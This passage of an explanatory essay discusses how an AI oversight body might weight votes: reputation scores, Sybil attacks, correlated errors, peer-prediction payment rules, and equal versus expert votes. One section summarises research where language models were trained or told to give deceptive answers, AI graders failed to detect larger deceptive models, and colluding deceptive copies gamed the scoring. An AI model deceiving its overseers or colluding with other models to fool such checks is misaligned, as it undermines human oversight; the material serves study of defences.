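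Liquid Rank, the system that Znidar and Kolonin extend, works similarly, but its scores do fade. In their example, each period's score is 80% of the old score plus 20% of the latest average rating, with each rating weighted by the rater's score. If a member does nothing, the score drifts toward a default of 0.5, so a score of 0.9 falls to about 0.54 after ten idle periods. The network can also blend in outside credentials, such as an identity check. If the check counts for 20% of the score, passing it raises that component from 0.5 to 1 and the overall score immediately from 0.5 to 0.6.

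Groups of users can inflate any score of this kind by rating one another highly. Liquid Rank could also give wealthy raters extra influence over who gains reputation, because its formula allows a rating to count for more when a larger payment or stake backs it. Znidar and Kolonin say they still need simulations to find out how well their version resists strategic manipulation.

#### Ranks awarded on evidence of work

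The Polkadot Technical Fellowship ranks its members, who are engineers working on the Polkadot blockchain. A member submits evidence of their work, and more senior members vote on whether to promote them. Members must also periodically justify keeping their rank, so someone who stops contributing can lose it. Opening extra accounts doesn't help much, because each would need a convincing body of work. However, senior members can favor friends or people who share their views. Members earn rank by building useful software, but a good engineer may still be a poor judge of which proposals are wise or which systems are safe.

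### Newcomers and cheap pseudonyms

All these scores belong to accounts, and in an open network people can abandon an account with a bad record. In *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2011) treat this as one of three main threats to reputation systems, along with dishonest ratings and Sybil attacks. If new accounts start at 0.5 by default, as in Znidar and Kolonin's example, a member whose score has fallen to 0.1 can immediately get a score of 0.5 by rejoining with a new account.

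The obvious answer is to distrust newcomers. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) asked whether a network could avoid this distrust. In their model, players meet in random pairs each period, and each either cooperates or cheats. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the other loses 1. A fixed share of the players leave each period, and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the full history of every pseudonym, but anyone can take a new one for free.

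If players had to keep the same name, they could all cooperate and punish anyone who had just cheated. With free pseudonyms, a player can cheat, gain an extra point and return as a newcomer. The players could threaten to stop cooperating after a single offense, but then one malicious person, or one mistake, would end cooperation for everyone.

Friedman and Resnick showed that newcomers can make cooperation possible by "paying their dues". When a newcomer meets an established player, the newcomer cooperates and the established player is allowed to cheat. Anyone who starts again under a new name has to go through this again, which is enough to keep players honest. If a tenth of the players leave each period, the average payoff is about 0.95, compared with 1 when names are permanent.

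They also proved that no stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large population with occasional mistakes, as long as fewer than 30% of players leave each period. Established players must expect to do sufficiently better than newcomers, or they would gain by cheating and rejoining. Taking something from newcomers and giving it to established players creates that difference with the least loss in total payoff. When an established player cheats a newcomer, the pair's total payoff falls from 2 to 1, but if both cheated it would fall to 0.

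In a voting body, the dues would probably be a period with little or no vote. The loss could then be far greater than 5%. If the 0.9 voter in the earlier group were a newcomer without a vote, the remaining four would be right only about 65% of the time, with ties settled by a coin toss.

The comparison is limited because Friedman and Resnick treat reputation as a reason to behave well and deliberately leave out its use as a sign of skill, while a voting body needs both. A newcomer with strong outside evidence of skill could reasonably get some votes immediately, but the body would have to check that the evidence belonged to that person.

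Charging for new accounts is another option, but a fee that deters rich people may exclude poor ones. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which rich players care only a hundredth as much about money as poor players do. If a tenth of players leave each period, a poor player expects to gain about 10 points over a lifetime in the network and won't pay more than that to join. But the fee would have to be about 100 to stop a rich player from cheating for one extra point.

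### Ratings that survive fake accounts

A Sybil attacker can keep a bad account and create fake accounts that rate it highly. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, asked which scoring methods would withstand this. They treated the accounts and their ratings of one another as a fixed graph, to which an attacker can freely add accounts that rate one another in any way. They called a scoring method symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings, so that two accounts that swapped places in the graph would also swap scores. They found that no symmetric method is Sybil-proof, apart from trivial ones that rank everyone equally.

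In the proof, a member who ranks below the top account creates a fake copy of every account in the network and has the copies rate one another exactly as the originals do. The two halves of the graph are now identical, so a symmetric method must give the copy of the top account the same score as the original. The member owns that copy and so ties for first place. Loiseau's notes give a stronger version of the theorem, in which no symmetric method is safe even if an attacker can add only one account.

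To escape the result, a method has to treat some accounts differently from the start. One approach chooses a trusted account and measures how much trust can flow from it to each of the others, with each rating limiting how much can pass. An attacker's fake accounts can receive only the trust that honest people have given the attacker. If those ratings let through 5 units, no fake account can score more than 5, however many the attacker creates.

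That would be good enough for choosing one person to trade with, but it fails in a vote. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) point out in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that the attacker's combined score can still grow without limit. The method calculates each account's flow separately, so 1,000 fake accounts with 5 units each could cast 5,000 votes.

*Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time* (Hopcroft and Sheldon, 2008) describes a method that does limit the total. Imagine someone starting at a trusted account and repeatedly following a random positive rating to another account, with a 15% chance at each step of going back to start again. An account's score is the probability that this person reaches it before going back. In PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, the score depends on how often the person visits, so two pages that link only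 to each other can send the person back and forth and triple or quadruple a page's score. Counting only the first visit prevents this. If all walks start from trusted accounts, Hopcroft and Sheldon's bounds imply that an attacker and all their fake accounts can together have less than eight times the score of the attacker's main account. That is much better than no limit, but a nearly eightfold gain could still swing a close vote.

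Hopcroft and Sheldon argue that Cheng and Friedman set a very strict test, since a method fails if any account can improve its rank at all. Limiting the damage may be enough for a network. *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) proposes a system and proves it correct under very pessimistic assumptions.

These defenses shift much of the power to whoever chooses the trusted accounts. Stannat and colleagues argue that EigenTrust isn't fully decentralized because it reserves part of its trust for users selected in advance. In an oversight body, the founders would have to name the first trusted judges, and people unknown to those judges or their contacts would have no votes. A company that wanted to control the body could concentrate on influencing whom the founders choose.

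### What verified identity would fix

Identity checks would prevent fresh starts and make fake accounts much harder to create, but members would lose some privacy. Friedman and Resnick give the example of support forums for people with AIDS, who may not join if others can find out who they are. An employee who thinks a product is dangerous might avoid voting under their own name for a similar reason.

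Members don't necessarily have to reveal their names to one another. Friedman and Resnick proposed an intermediary that would check each person's identity and certify one permanent pseudonym for them in each community, so that a member who misbehaved couldn't return with a clean certified name. The intermediary would sign the pseudonym without seeing it, using a method called a blind signature. Friedman and Resnick compare this to signing a sealed envelope that contains carbon paper, which copies the signature onto the letter inside. When the member later showed the signed pseudonym, the intermediary would know who had joined but not which pseudonym they used, although it might guess if a new pseudonym appeared immediately after someone applied.

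Ford and Strauss suggested "pseudonym parties", where each person collects one pseudonym in person. Members don't have to reveal their legal names, but the method excludes people who can't attend. Other networks rely on a company to run the whole system. *Foundations of Peer-to-Peer Reputation* (Stokkink, Stannat and Pouwelse, 2020) contrasts decades of academic proposals for open reputation systems with eBay, which had by then run a marketplace on its own reputation scores for 25 years.

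People can collude even when each account is known to belong to a different person. Fifty employees of one company could pass every identity check and still give one another excellent ratings.

### When voters make the same mistakes

Even honest voters with accurate scores can mislead the group if they tend to be wrong on the same questions. The proof of the log-odds formula multiplies the evidence from each vote, and this step is valid only if voters make mistakes independently.

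Suppose a group has one expert who is right 90% of the time and eight voters who are each right 60% of the time. If all nine are independent, the formula makes the group right slightly more than 90% of the time. But if the eight all rely on the same safety report and always vote the same way, they provide one person's worth of evidence, and the formula counts it eight times. Their combined weight is 3.24 against the expert's 2.20, so they win every vote, and the group's accuracy falls to 60% even though each person's score is still accurate.

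Even partly correlated errors can make a group of experts much less informative. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* gives a formula in which *J* experts who each estimate a number, and whose errors have a correlation of *ρ*, are worth *J*/(1 + (*J* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, a hundred experts are worth about 3.3, and adding more would make almost no difference. The formula doesn't carry over exactly to yes-or-no votes, but voters can duplicate each other's evidence in the same way.

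Shapley and Grofman suggest dividing the voters into blocs whose members think alike, finding the best way to decide within each bloc, and then giving each bloc a single weight based on its competence. In the example above, the eight voters would together get a weight of 0.41, and the expert's vote would decide the outcome. This works well if the blocs are nearly independent.

For some patterns of error, no set of weights gives the best result. In another of Shapley and Grofman's examples, one of three voters is certain to be wrong, though nobody knows which, and the other two are each right 90% of the time. A majority vote is right 81% of the time. But if all three agree, they must all be wrong, so the group can be right 82% of the time by following a two-to-one majority and doing the opposite of a unanimous vote. No weighted vote can do this, because gaining a competent voter's support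 never makes an option lose.

To correct for shared errors, a network has to measure them, which takes much more data than measuring competence. A group of 100 people has 100 competences to measure but 4,950 pairs whose errors might be correlated. Scores based on individual accuracy also give no credit for being wrong at different times from everyone else. But *The Composition of Optimally Wise Crowds* found that in large forecasting groups, greater diversity among the forecasts can offset a loss of individual accuracy. Scores based on other members' opinions could make matters worse. If people give high ratings to those who agree with them, the members with the most votes will tend to think alike, and the group will count the same evidence several times.

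## The case for paying people to report honestly

Voting weights decide how much each judgment counts, but they don't make anyone judge carefully or report what they found. In the earlier group of five, one expert who was right 90% of the time had enough weight to decide every question. If that expert starts guessing instead of reading the evidence, the group is right only half the time. In *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) describe the same worry about online courses where students grade one another, because students may work hard on the screening test for graders and then stop trying. Peer prediction researchers therefore focus on the payment for each report rather than its weight.

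If the correct answer will soon come out, a body can score people's reports against it with the Brier rule and doesn't need to compare the reports with one another. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann 2024), a review of more than 25 payment methods, lists cases where waiting for the answer fails. A government usually can't score an adviser on a policy it rejected. Rewards for forecasts about the distant future arrive too late to motivate anyone. And if a firm promises to pay an expert next quarter for accurately estimating its risk of bankruptcy, the expert has an incentive to report a risk of zero, because the firm can pay only if it survives. Experts on global catastrophes face the same incentive.

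### Why paying for agreement fails

Suppose a body asks two raters, working separately, to examine each new AI model and report "dangerous" or "safe". One model in five is dangerous. A rater who does the work spots 60% of the dangerous models and wrongly sees danger in 10% of the safe ones. Each rater then sees danger in 20% of all models, and their findings on the same model combine like this:

| | Second rater sees danger | Second rater sees none |
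|---|---|---|
| First rater sees danger | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| First rater sees none | 0.12 | 0.68 |

When the first rater sees danger, the second also sees it 40% of the time (0.08 / 0.20). If the body pays each rater $1 whenever their reports match, a rater who has seen danger expects $0.40 for reporting it and $0.60 for saying "safe". The rater therefore expects to earn more by hiding the danger, even though there is a 60% chance that the model really is dangerous.

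Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, give the example of an eBay seller with an excellent history. A buyer who has a bad experience still expects the next buyer to have a good one, so a reward for agreement would discourage the complaint. Such a reward also discourages people from using specialist knowledge. Lehmann imagines a game that rewards players for giving a picture the same label. Someone who recognizes an Iberian lynx has a better chance of the reward by writing "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Some blockchain systems nevertheless pay for agreement, including Kleros and UMA, which settles questions about outside events by a vote weighted by stake.

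### Paying more for rarer answers

One remedy is to pay more for a match on a rare answer. Suppose the body pays $1 divided by the answer's usual frequency, which comes to $5 for a match on "dangerous" and $1.25 for a match on "safe". A rater who has seen danger expects 0.4 × $5 = $2.00 for reporting it and 0.6 × $1.25 = $0.75 for hiding it. A rater who has seen no danger expects $1.06 for reporting "safe" and $0.75 for reporting "dangerous". Honest reporting pays more in both cases, as long as the other rater is honest too.

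The payments work because they reward the answer whose probability has risen most in proportion, rather than the most likely answer. When one rater sees danger, the chance that the other also sees it doubles from 20% to 40%, while the chance that the other sees none falls from 80% to 60%.

Raters can earn more by ignoring the models. If both always say "dangerous", they get $5 every time, compared with an average of $1.25 for honest work. Neither gains by switching to "safe" alone, because their reports would no longer match. If both always say "safe", they get $1.25, the same as for honest work, without examining anything.

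Dasgupta and Ghosh's solution is to use each rater's reports on several tasks. In its simplest form, the reward for a report is:

(1 if the two raters' reports on the same model match, otherwise 0) − (1 if their reports on two different models match, otherwise 0)

Honest raters agree on the same model with probability 0.08 + 0.68 = 0.76. Their ratings of two unrelated models match with probability 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68, which is high because most models look safe. Their average reward is 0.76 − 0.68 = 0.08. If both always say "dangerous", they agree every time, whether they rate the same model or different ones, so their reward is zero. Always saying "safe" or answering at random also earns zero.

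An honest rater also has no reason to lie about a particular model. If the rater sees danger and reports it, the report matches the other rater's report on that model 40% of the time and on a different model 20% of the time, for a net gain of 0.2. If the rater says "safe" instead, those rates are 60% and 80%, for a net loss of 0.2.

Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that no equilibrium pays more than the one in which everyone works hard and tells the truth. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which nobody can earn more by changing only their own. Raters who all reversed their findings would earn the same, but they would have to do the same work first. The proof covers yes-or-no questions and raters who make independent errors, are at least as accurate as a coin toss and don't know who their partner is.

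The reward also rises quickly with skill. In Dasgupta and Ghosh's model, if both raters have competence *p* and a share *d* of the models is dangerous, the average reward is proportional to (2*p* − 1)² × *d*(1 − *d*). Two raters with a competence of 0.9 earn sixteen times as much as two with 0.6. But the reward shrinks when dangerous models are rare. If one model in a hundred is dangerous, the average reward is about a twenty-fifth of what it would be if half were, so the body would need to pay far more per point to make the work worthwhile.

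Luck has a large effect on these scores. Each report earns 1, 0 or −1, while honest work adds only 0.08 on average. In the running example, roughly one honest rater in ten would still have a score below zero after 100 reports. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022) argue in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* that researchers should test whether people's final rewards are fair, as well as whether the rules resist strategic reporting. In *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, Shnayder and Parkes simulated several methods on three million assessments from edX online courses and compared how much the scores varied. Fairness matters especially if an oversight body turns the scores into voting weights. *Collective Revelation* proposes a method that, without ground truth, pays for honesty and gives better-informed experts more influence.

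### Methods for a single question

A body that reviews a handful of very different AI models each year may not have enough similar tasks to compare. Two older methods can work with a single question.

Miller and colleagues proposed the first, and gave peer prediction its name. Each rater reports only what they saw. The body then works out what that report implies about a second rater's answer, and scores the implied forecast against the answer the second rater gives. If *g*(*b* | *a*) is the probability that the second rater reports *b* when the first has seen *a*, one version of the score is:

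score = log *g*(second rater's report | first rater's report)

In the running example, a report of "dangerous" implies a 40% chance that the second rater also says "dangerous", and a report of "safe" implies a 15% chance. A rater who has seen danger expects a score of 0.4 × log 0.4 + 0.6 × log 0.6, or −0.67, for reporting it, and 0.4 × log 0.15 + 0.6 × log 0.85, or −0.86, for saying "safe". The body can offset the negative scores by adding a constant to everyone's pay, which doesn't change which report is best. It can also multiply the scores to cover the cost of the work. If examining a model costs a rater $50 in time, each point has to be worth about $1,400, because doing the work raises the expected score by 0.037 over saying "safe" without looking.

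The body must know all these probabilities in advance, the raters must agree with it about them, and the raters must see independent evidence about each model. Miller and colleagues showed that honesty is then an equilibrium, but it isn't the only one, and raters can earn more by giving the same report regardless of the evidence. The table gives the average reward per report under each method when both raters follow the same strategy.

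| Method | Honest work | Always "safe" | Always "dangerous" |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 for a match | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/frequency for a match | 1.25 | 1.25 | 5.00 |
| Miller and colleagues' log score | −0.47 | −0.16 | −0.92 |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh's difference | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |

Under the log score, the most profitable habit is to call every model safe, which would suit developers very well.

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, from 2004, doesn't require the body to know the probabilities. As Lehmann explains, it asks each person for their own answer and for a prediction of how other people will answer. Let *xₖ* be the share of people who give answer *k*, and *yₖ* the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. A person who gives answer *k*, and who predicts a share *pⱼ* for each possible answer *j*, receives:

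log(*xₖ*/*yₖ*) + *α* × the sum over all answers *j* of *xⱼ* log(*pⱼ*/*xⱼ*)

The first part rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The second part rewards accurate predictions and reaches its maximum of zero when the prediction is exactly right. The positive number *α* sets how much the predictions count.

The first part encourages honesty because people who hold a view tend to expect it to be more common than other people do. Suppose a large crowd of the raters in the example examines a dangerous model. The 60% who see danger predict that 40% of the crowd will report it, and the rest predict 15%. The geometric mean of these predictions is 27%, so "dangerous" is more common than predicted and earns log(0.60/0.27), or 0.80, while "safe" earns −0.54. If the model is safe, "dangerous" earns −0.50 and "safe" earns 0.09. A rater who has seen danger doesn't know which kind of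 model it is, but expects to earn 0.28 for reporting the danger and −0.29 for hiding it.

Prelec's method needs a large crowd whose members still start from the same beliefs, although the body doesn't have to know what those beliefs are. Lehmann notes that people's starting beliefs are often very different. The method also has dishonest equilibria that pay as much as honesty. For example, if everyone swaps the two answers in both their reports and their predictions, every score stays the same.

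All these methods assume that raters care only about their pay for reporting. Lehmann points out that an adviser who wants a particular decision needs different incentives. Under the 1/frequency scheme, a rater who has seen danger gains 1.25 units by reporting it. If a developer offers that rater $10,000 to say "safe", each unit must be worth more than $8,000 to keep the rater honest. Developers could offer much more than $10,000 to get an important model released.

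### What people did when researchers tried it

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) is the clearest test of whether people settle on honesty or on blind agreement. The researchers recruited about 2,000 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and had most of them play in groups of three or four. In each round, the players imagined visiting one of two houses on Halloween. One house gave out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%, and both otherwise gave gummy bears. Each player privately received a candy and reported its kind to a clown, who used a published table to pay the players based on how their reports compared. Nobody could check whether a report was true. Each group stayed together for 20 or 30 rounds, and its players could see a summary of past reports but couldn't talk.

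The researchers tried four payment tables. All of them made honesty an equilibrium, but they differed in how well other strategies paid.

| Payment table | Average pay for honesty | Pay for coordinating | Games that settled on honesty | Games that settled on coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.91 | $1.50 if all say "M&M's" | 5% | About 46% on "M&M's" |
| 2 | $0.98 | $1.50 if all give the same answer | Under 4% | 36% on "gummy bears" |
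| 3 | About $0.90 | $1.50 for three players and $0.90 for the fourth, if one always differs | None | Under 5% |
| 4 | $0.50 | $0.15 if all give the same answer | None | Under 2% |

With the first two tables, many groups found an answer that paid well and repeated it no matter which candy they got. The last two tables made this harder or less profitable and largely stopped it, but didn't make players honest. With the third table, more than half of them used a strategy close to answering at random.

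In a fifth version, 411 people played alone for a flat $0.90 a round. Two-thirds told the truth throughout, although lying would not have reduced their pay. With the first table, only about 15% told the truth throughout. Gao and colleagues concluded that peer prediction may do harm when telling the truth is as easy as acting strategically.

The flat-pay players saw nobody else's claims, which may account for some of the difference. Telling the truth also took no work, because the players only had to say which candy was on the screen. Examining an AI model takes a lot of work, and flat pay gives raters no reason to do it. The experiment also didn't test Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, which pays nothing for blind agreement. But the experiment does show that ordinary people can find a profitable convention within 20 rounds without speaking to one another. Professional raters who worked together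 for years would have a much better chance of finding one.

Some tests of the Bayesian Truth Serum have had more favorable results. In 2013 Weaver and Prelec asked people which names and terms they recognized from a list that included invented ones. With the truth serum, people claimed to recognize fewer items overall and fewer of the invented ones. In another of their experiments, people giving real money gave 44% of their earnings, while people asked hypothetically said they would give 77%. The truth serum lowered the hypothetical figure to 47%. Barrage and Lee found a smaller effect in 2010, when students voted on donating to a public good. When the donation was real, 40% voted for it, compared with 81% when it was hypothetical. The truth serum lowered the hypothetical figure only to 66%. In 2022 Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic found that the truth serum made no difference to answers to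 ordinary survey questions about health, well-being and language skills.

Lehmann points out that in nearly all these tests, the researchers didn't explain the scoring. They just told people that honest answers would earn the most, which Lehmann calls the "intimidation method". The results therefore show mainly that people respond to this assurance, which might have worked just as well without any scoring behind it. In one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, however, people got no such assurance but saw their scores after each question. They gradually claimed to recognize fewer invented items, which is weak evidence that the scores themselves encourage honesty. An oversight body would probably have to publish its rules, and raters with money at stake would study them for weaknesses.

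A simpler method did well in a 2021 test that required some effort. Karger and colleagues gave 1,284 people ten forecasting tasks and paid each person either a flat fee, a reward for accuracy, or a reward for coming close to the predictions of a separate team of highly skilled forecasters. The last group was significantly more accurate than the flat-fee group. It was about as accurate as the group rewarded for accuracy, spent as much time on the questions and consulted as many sources. But people in the last group could reasonably assume that the skilled forecasters would be close to the truth, so the best way to match them was to try to be accurate. Two groups of ordinary raters who had to predict each other might behave differently. Lehmann judges the evidence for all these methods "sparse and generally weak" and does not yet recommend them for science, policy or business.

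### Scoring AI models against one another

Peer prediction can also score reports by AI models, which is useful when the models know more than anyone available to check them. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, have several models answer the same question and use a separate, often much smaller, model as a predictor. The predictor estimates how likely one model's answer is, first without help and then after reading another model's answer. The model that supplied the help scores:

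log(probability of the other answer after reading this one) − log(probability of the other answer beforehand)

An honest, informative answer should make the other answers easier to predict. The predictor doesn't need to know which answer is right.

The researchers tested the method on 37,079 questions with known answers, which they used only to check the results. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, and it regained most of the lost accuracy, even though the predictor was about sixty times smaller. The usual alternative is to have another AI model grade the answers. When the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times larger than the grader, the grader was worse than random guessing at telling honest answers from deceptive ones. Peer prediction still worked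 when the deceptive model was more than 100 times larger than the predictor. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak predictor has to rely more on the answer it reads, so a misleading answer harms its forecast more and gets a lower score.

The method was much less useful in some subjects than in others. Across topics within mathematics, the correlation between a model's score and its true accuracy was 0.80, and in biology it was 0.82. In the humanities it was only 0.02, and in general knowledge it was −0.56, so higher scores went with lower accuracy. Using a larger predictor could also make the scores worse. When the predictor had 7 billion parameters, almost as many as the largest model it was scoring, correct individual answers tended to score slightly lower than wrong ones.

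Models can also collude, or deceive in the same way without colluding. In one test, Qiu and colleagues used four copies of a model and told some of them to deceive. With a fairly large predictor, the method penalized deception when one copy deceived but rewarded it when two or more did. A much smaller predictor generally still favored honesty, though results were mixed when three copies deceived. These were open models, the largest from 2024, and the researchers had told most of the deceptive ones to deceive. Today's frontier models might coordinate more skillfully.

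*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) tested a measure closely related to Dasgupta and Ghosh's difference. A detection method's AUC is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen good item above a randomly chosen bad one, so a coin toss would score 0.5. On answers altered to fool the evaluation, the measure kept an AUC above 0.70, while AI graders fell to between 0.54 and 0.67. That is a clear advantage, but at 0.70 the measure would still rank three in ten pairs wrongly.

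### Cheap signals that everyone can see

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule stops raters from profiting by always giving the same answer, but they can still profit from a shortcut whose answer varies from task to task. Suppose each AI model comes with a safety report, and the raters all call a model dangerous if its report is among the shortest fifth. Their ratings of the same model always match, while their ratings of different models match 68% of the time, as before. Each rater therefore earns 1 − 0.68 = 0.32, four times the reward for honest work, without reading the reports. The proof that honesty pays best doesn't apply here, because it assumes that raters can learn nothing about a task without doing the work.

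AI models now offer raters a better shortcut, since people who ask the same model often get the same answer. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, cite an estimate that up to 40% of Mechanical Turk workers had used language models to cheat on a summarizing task. They propose that the organizer collect the shortcut answers too. The scoring rule then compares reports on different tasks only where the shortcut gives the same answer. If the shortcut is length, the rule compares short reports with short ones and long with long. Raters who go by length then agree just as often on different models as on the same one, and earn zero.

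Zhang and colleagues tested this on real human ratings of offensive comments and AI answers, after replacing some of the raters with simulated cheats that copied GPT-4, answered at random, or usually gave the most common answer. On 10,461 comparisons between AI answers, the new rule picked out the cheats with an average AUC of 0.85, against 0.70 for the older version, which ignored the shortcut. In the worst tenth of trials, the AUC was 0.77 or lower with the new rule and 0.43 or lower with the older one, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

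The method requires the organizer to guess which shortcut people are using, and it was reliable only when the organizer and the cheaters used the same AI model. It also handles only simple cheating, such as copying some answers and doing the rest honestly. Zhang and colleagues say that catching people who do the work and then blend their findings with the shortcut's answers may require substantial checking against ground truth.

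### Spot checks

With spot checks, a body finds the correct answer for a random sample of tasks and pays people for accuracy on those. In theory, even a small chance of a check makes honest reporting the best strategy. As Lehmann explains, multiplying a Brier score by the chance of a check doesn't change which report gives the highest expected score. This holds whatever the other raters do, so raters gain nothing by agreeing on a shortcut.

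Getting people to do the work costs more. In the running example, a rater who calls every model safe without looking is right 80% of the time. A rater who does the work is right 84% of the time, because 60% of their alarms and 90% of their all-clears are correct. If the work costs $50 and the body checks every report, it has to pay $1,250 for each correct answer to make the extra four percentage points worth $50. If it checks only 5% of reports, it has to pay $25,000 for each correct answer it checks. The average payment is $1,050 per report either way, but with rare checks only about one report in 24 is paid, which may not appeal to people who need a steady income. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, $625 a point would cover the same work. They rejected random checks as too wasteful because an organizer could verify only a tiny fraction of the tasks.

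They suggested that trusted raters could help instead. If a task has any chance of including a rater who will certainly work and tell the truth, honest effort by everyone is essentially the only equilibrium, even if the body doesn't know who the trusted raters are. But a small chance gives the other raters only a small reason to change. If everyone else always says "safe" and 5% of partners are trusted, a rater who starts working honestly gains only 0.004 points per report, so each point would have to be worth $12,500 to cover the $50.

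Trusted raters help even less against a shared shortcut. A rater who judges by length earns 0.32 with each partner who does the same and nothing with a trusted one. An honest rater earns 0.08 with each trusted partner and nothing with the others. Honesty therefore pays better only if more than 80% of partners are trusted, and the body might then as well rely on the trusted raters alone.

Checks may be more useful for testing the payment rule than for setting everyone's pay. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing different predictors on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the one that works best. A body with human raters could similarly test whether raters with high peer-prediction scores were also more accurate on the questions it had checked. If they weren't, they had probably found a shortcut, even if the body couldn't tell which one. Someone would still have to choose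 the questions, establish the correct answers and change the rules when the scores went wrong, and a developer that wanted a favorable verdict would have good reason to influence that person.

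## The case for equal votes and for appointed bodies

Weighting votes requires a person or formula to rate voters' judgment, and anyone who can influence the ratings can influence the result. One response is to give each verified person an equal vote. Another is to appoint judges openly and hold them responsible for their decisions.

### When equal weights are safer

Institutions that survey economists about inflation can average the forecasts or give more weight to the economists with the best records. They usually take the plain average, which is hard to beat, according to *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026). Weights that should be optimal, given the forecasters' past errors, often do worse. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) describes Smith and Wallis's explanation of this "forecast combination puzzle". If the best weights are close to equal, mistakes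 in estimating them can reduce accuracy more than the right weights would improve it.

Suppose two analysts estimate how many days a job will take. Their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, with a typical size of 10 days for the first analyst and 12 for the second. The plain average of their estimates has a typical error of 7.8 days. The best possible weights, 59% for the first analyst and 41% for the second, reduce this only to 7.7 days, while swapping the weights raises it to 8.2.

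If the group has seen only five past estimates from each analyst, the less accurate analyst will have the better record about 35% of the time. Weights based on such short records give a typical error of 8.3 days. The group would need nearly 30 past estimates from each analyst before weighting beat the plain average. A body that reviewed a handful of AI models a year could take many years to settle that many cases.

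Some researchers think equal weights are overrated. In *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) argue that the usual tests often miss real differences in accuracy, which favors the simple average. In *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, Su, Guo and Zhang (2026) present a method that predicted Walmart sales and economic indicators better than the standard methods did. It gives more weight to forecasters with good records but less to anyone whose current forecast is far from the rest. Su and colleagues acknowledge that such a person may have valuable private information, so in a safety review the method could reduce the weight of the only person who found the flaw.

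Equal weights also do badly when many voters are worse than a coin toss. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* describes simulations of five voters whose chance of being right could be anywhere from 0 to 1. A simple majority was right only half the time. Weights based on past answers did better, though the log-odds formula needed about 60 answers per voter to outperform a more cautious rule. That rule set each weight at the voter's past share of correct answers minus one half, so a short perfect record could not produce an enormous weight.

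The statistical case for equal votes is therefore strongest when voters are about equally competent, usually better than chance, and have short records.

### Why an equal say might matter in itself

Equal votes may also give people who lose a vote a reason to accept the result. *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* (Viehoff, 2014) argues that people should obey a democratic law because everyone had an equal say in it and disobeying it fails to respect that equality. The argument assumes that people bound by a common decision are entitled to relate to one another as equals, and that an unequal vote violates this entitlement.

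Voting also protects people's interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of African Americans, who secured many more benefits from the state after they regained the right to vote in 1965. If only AI engineers voted on AI models, they might overlook harms that mostly affect other people, even if they meant well.

The philosopher David Estlund has a strong objection to the argument from equality. A coin toss also treats everyone equally, so fairness alone can't explain why people should vote. Defenders of voting have to add that votes carry information about people's interests and judgments, which a coin toss doesn't use. But if the quality of decisions matters too, someone can ask why better-informed people shouldn't have more votes.

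### Should people who know more have more votes?

John Stuart Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), proposed giving everyone a vote but educated people two or more. He started from the premise that when two people share an interest in a decision, the wiser one's opinion is worth more. He thought people would feel insulted if they had no vote, but would accept a smaller say if they could see why someone else had a larger one.

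Mill called wealth a "supremely odious" basis for extra votes and rejected it except as a temporary makeshift because, he argued, luck has too much to do with who gets rich. He preferred education, skilled work or voluntary examinations open to everyone, including the poorest. He also insisted that the people with extra votes must never be able to outvote everyone else. If 10 people in a group of 100 qualified, for example, each could have at most eight votes, because nine each would give them 90 votes, as many as the other 90 people combined.

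Estlund calls rule by the knowledgeable "epistocracy". Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, defends a stricter version, in which people who fail a test of basic political knowledge can't vote at all. He compares voters to a jury. If jurors ignored the evidence and convicted someone, the government would wrong that person by enforcing the verdict, even if the person was guilty. Brennan holds that people have a right not to have incompetent decision-makers force high-stakes decisions on them, and that elections are such decisions. He concludes that a fair competence test would be less unjust than letting everyone vote.

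#### Expertise and authority

Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know more about which ones are, but he denies that this knowledge gives them a right to rule. In an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, published by Cato Unbound (2006), he called the inference from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy" and summed up his objection as "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Estlund thinks political power needs a justification that a wide range of reasonable people could accept, even if some of them hold mistaken views.

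Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best", if true, is a better reason than "because there are more of us". Brennan replies more carefully that he only needs to show that incompetent people should not be bosses, not that experts should be. He concedes that reasonable people would disagree about any test of competence, but points out that they also disagree about the voting age. Some 17-year-olds would vote better than many adults, yet most people consider their exclusion a minor injustice at worst.

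#### Tests that favor some groups

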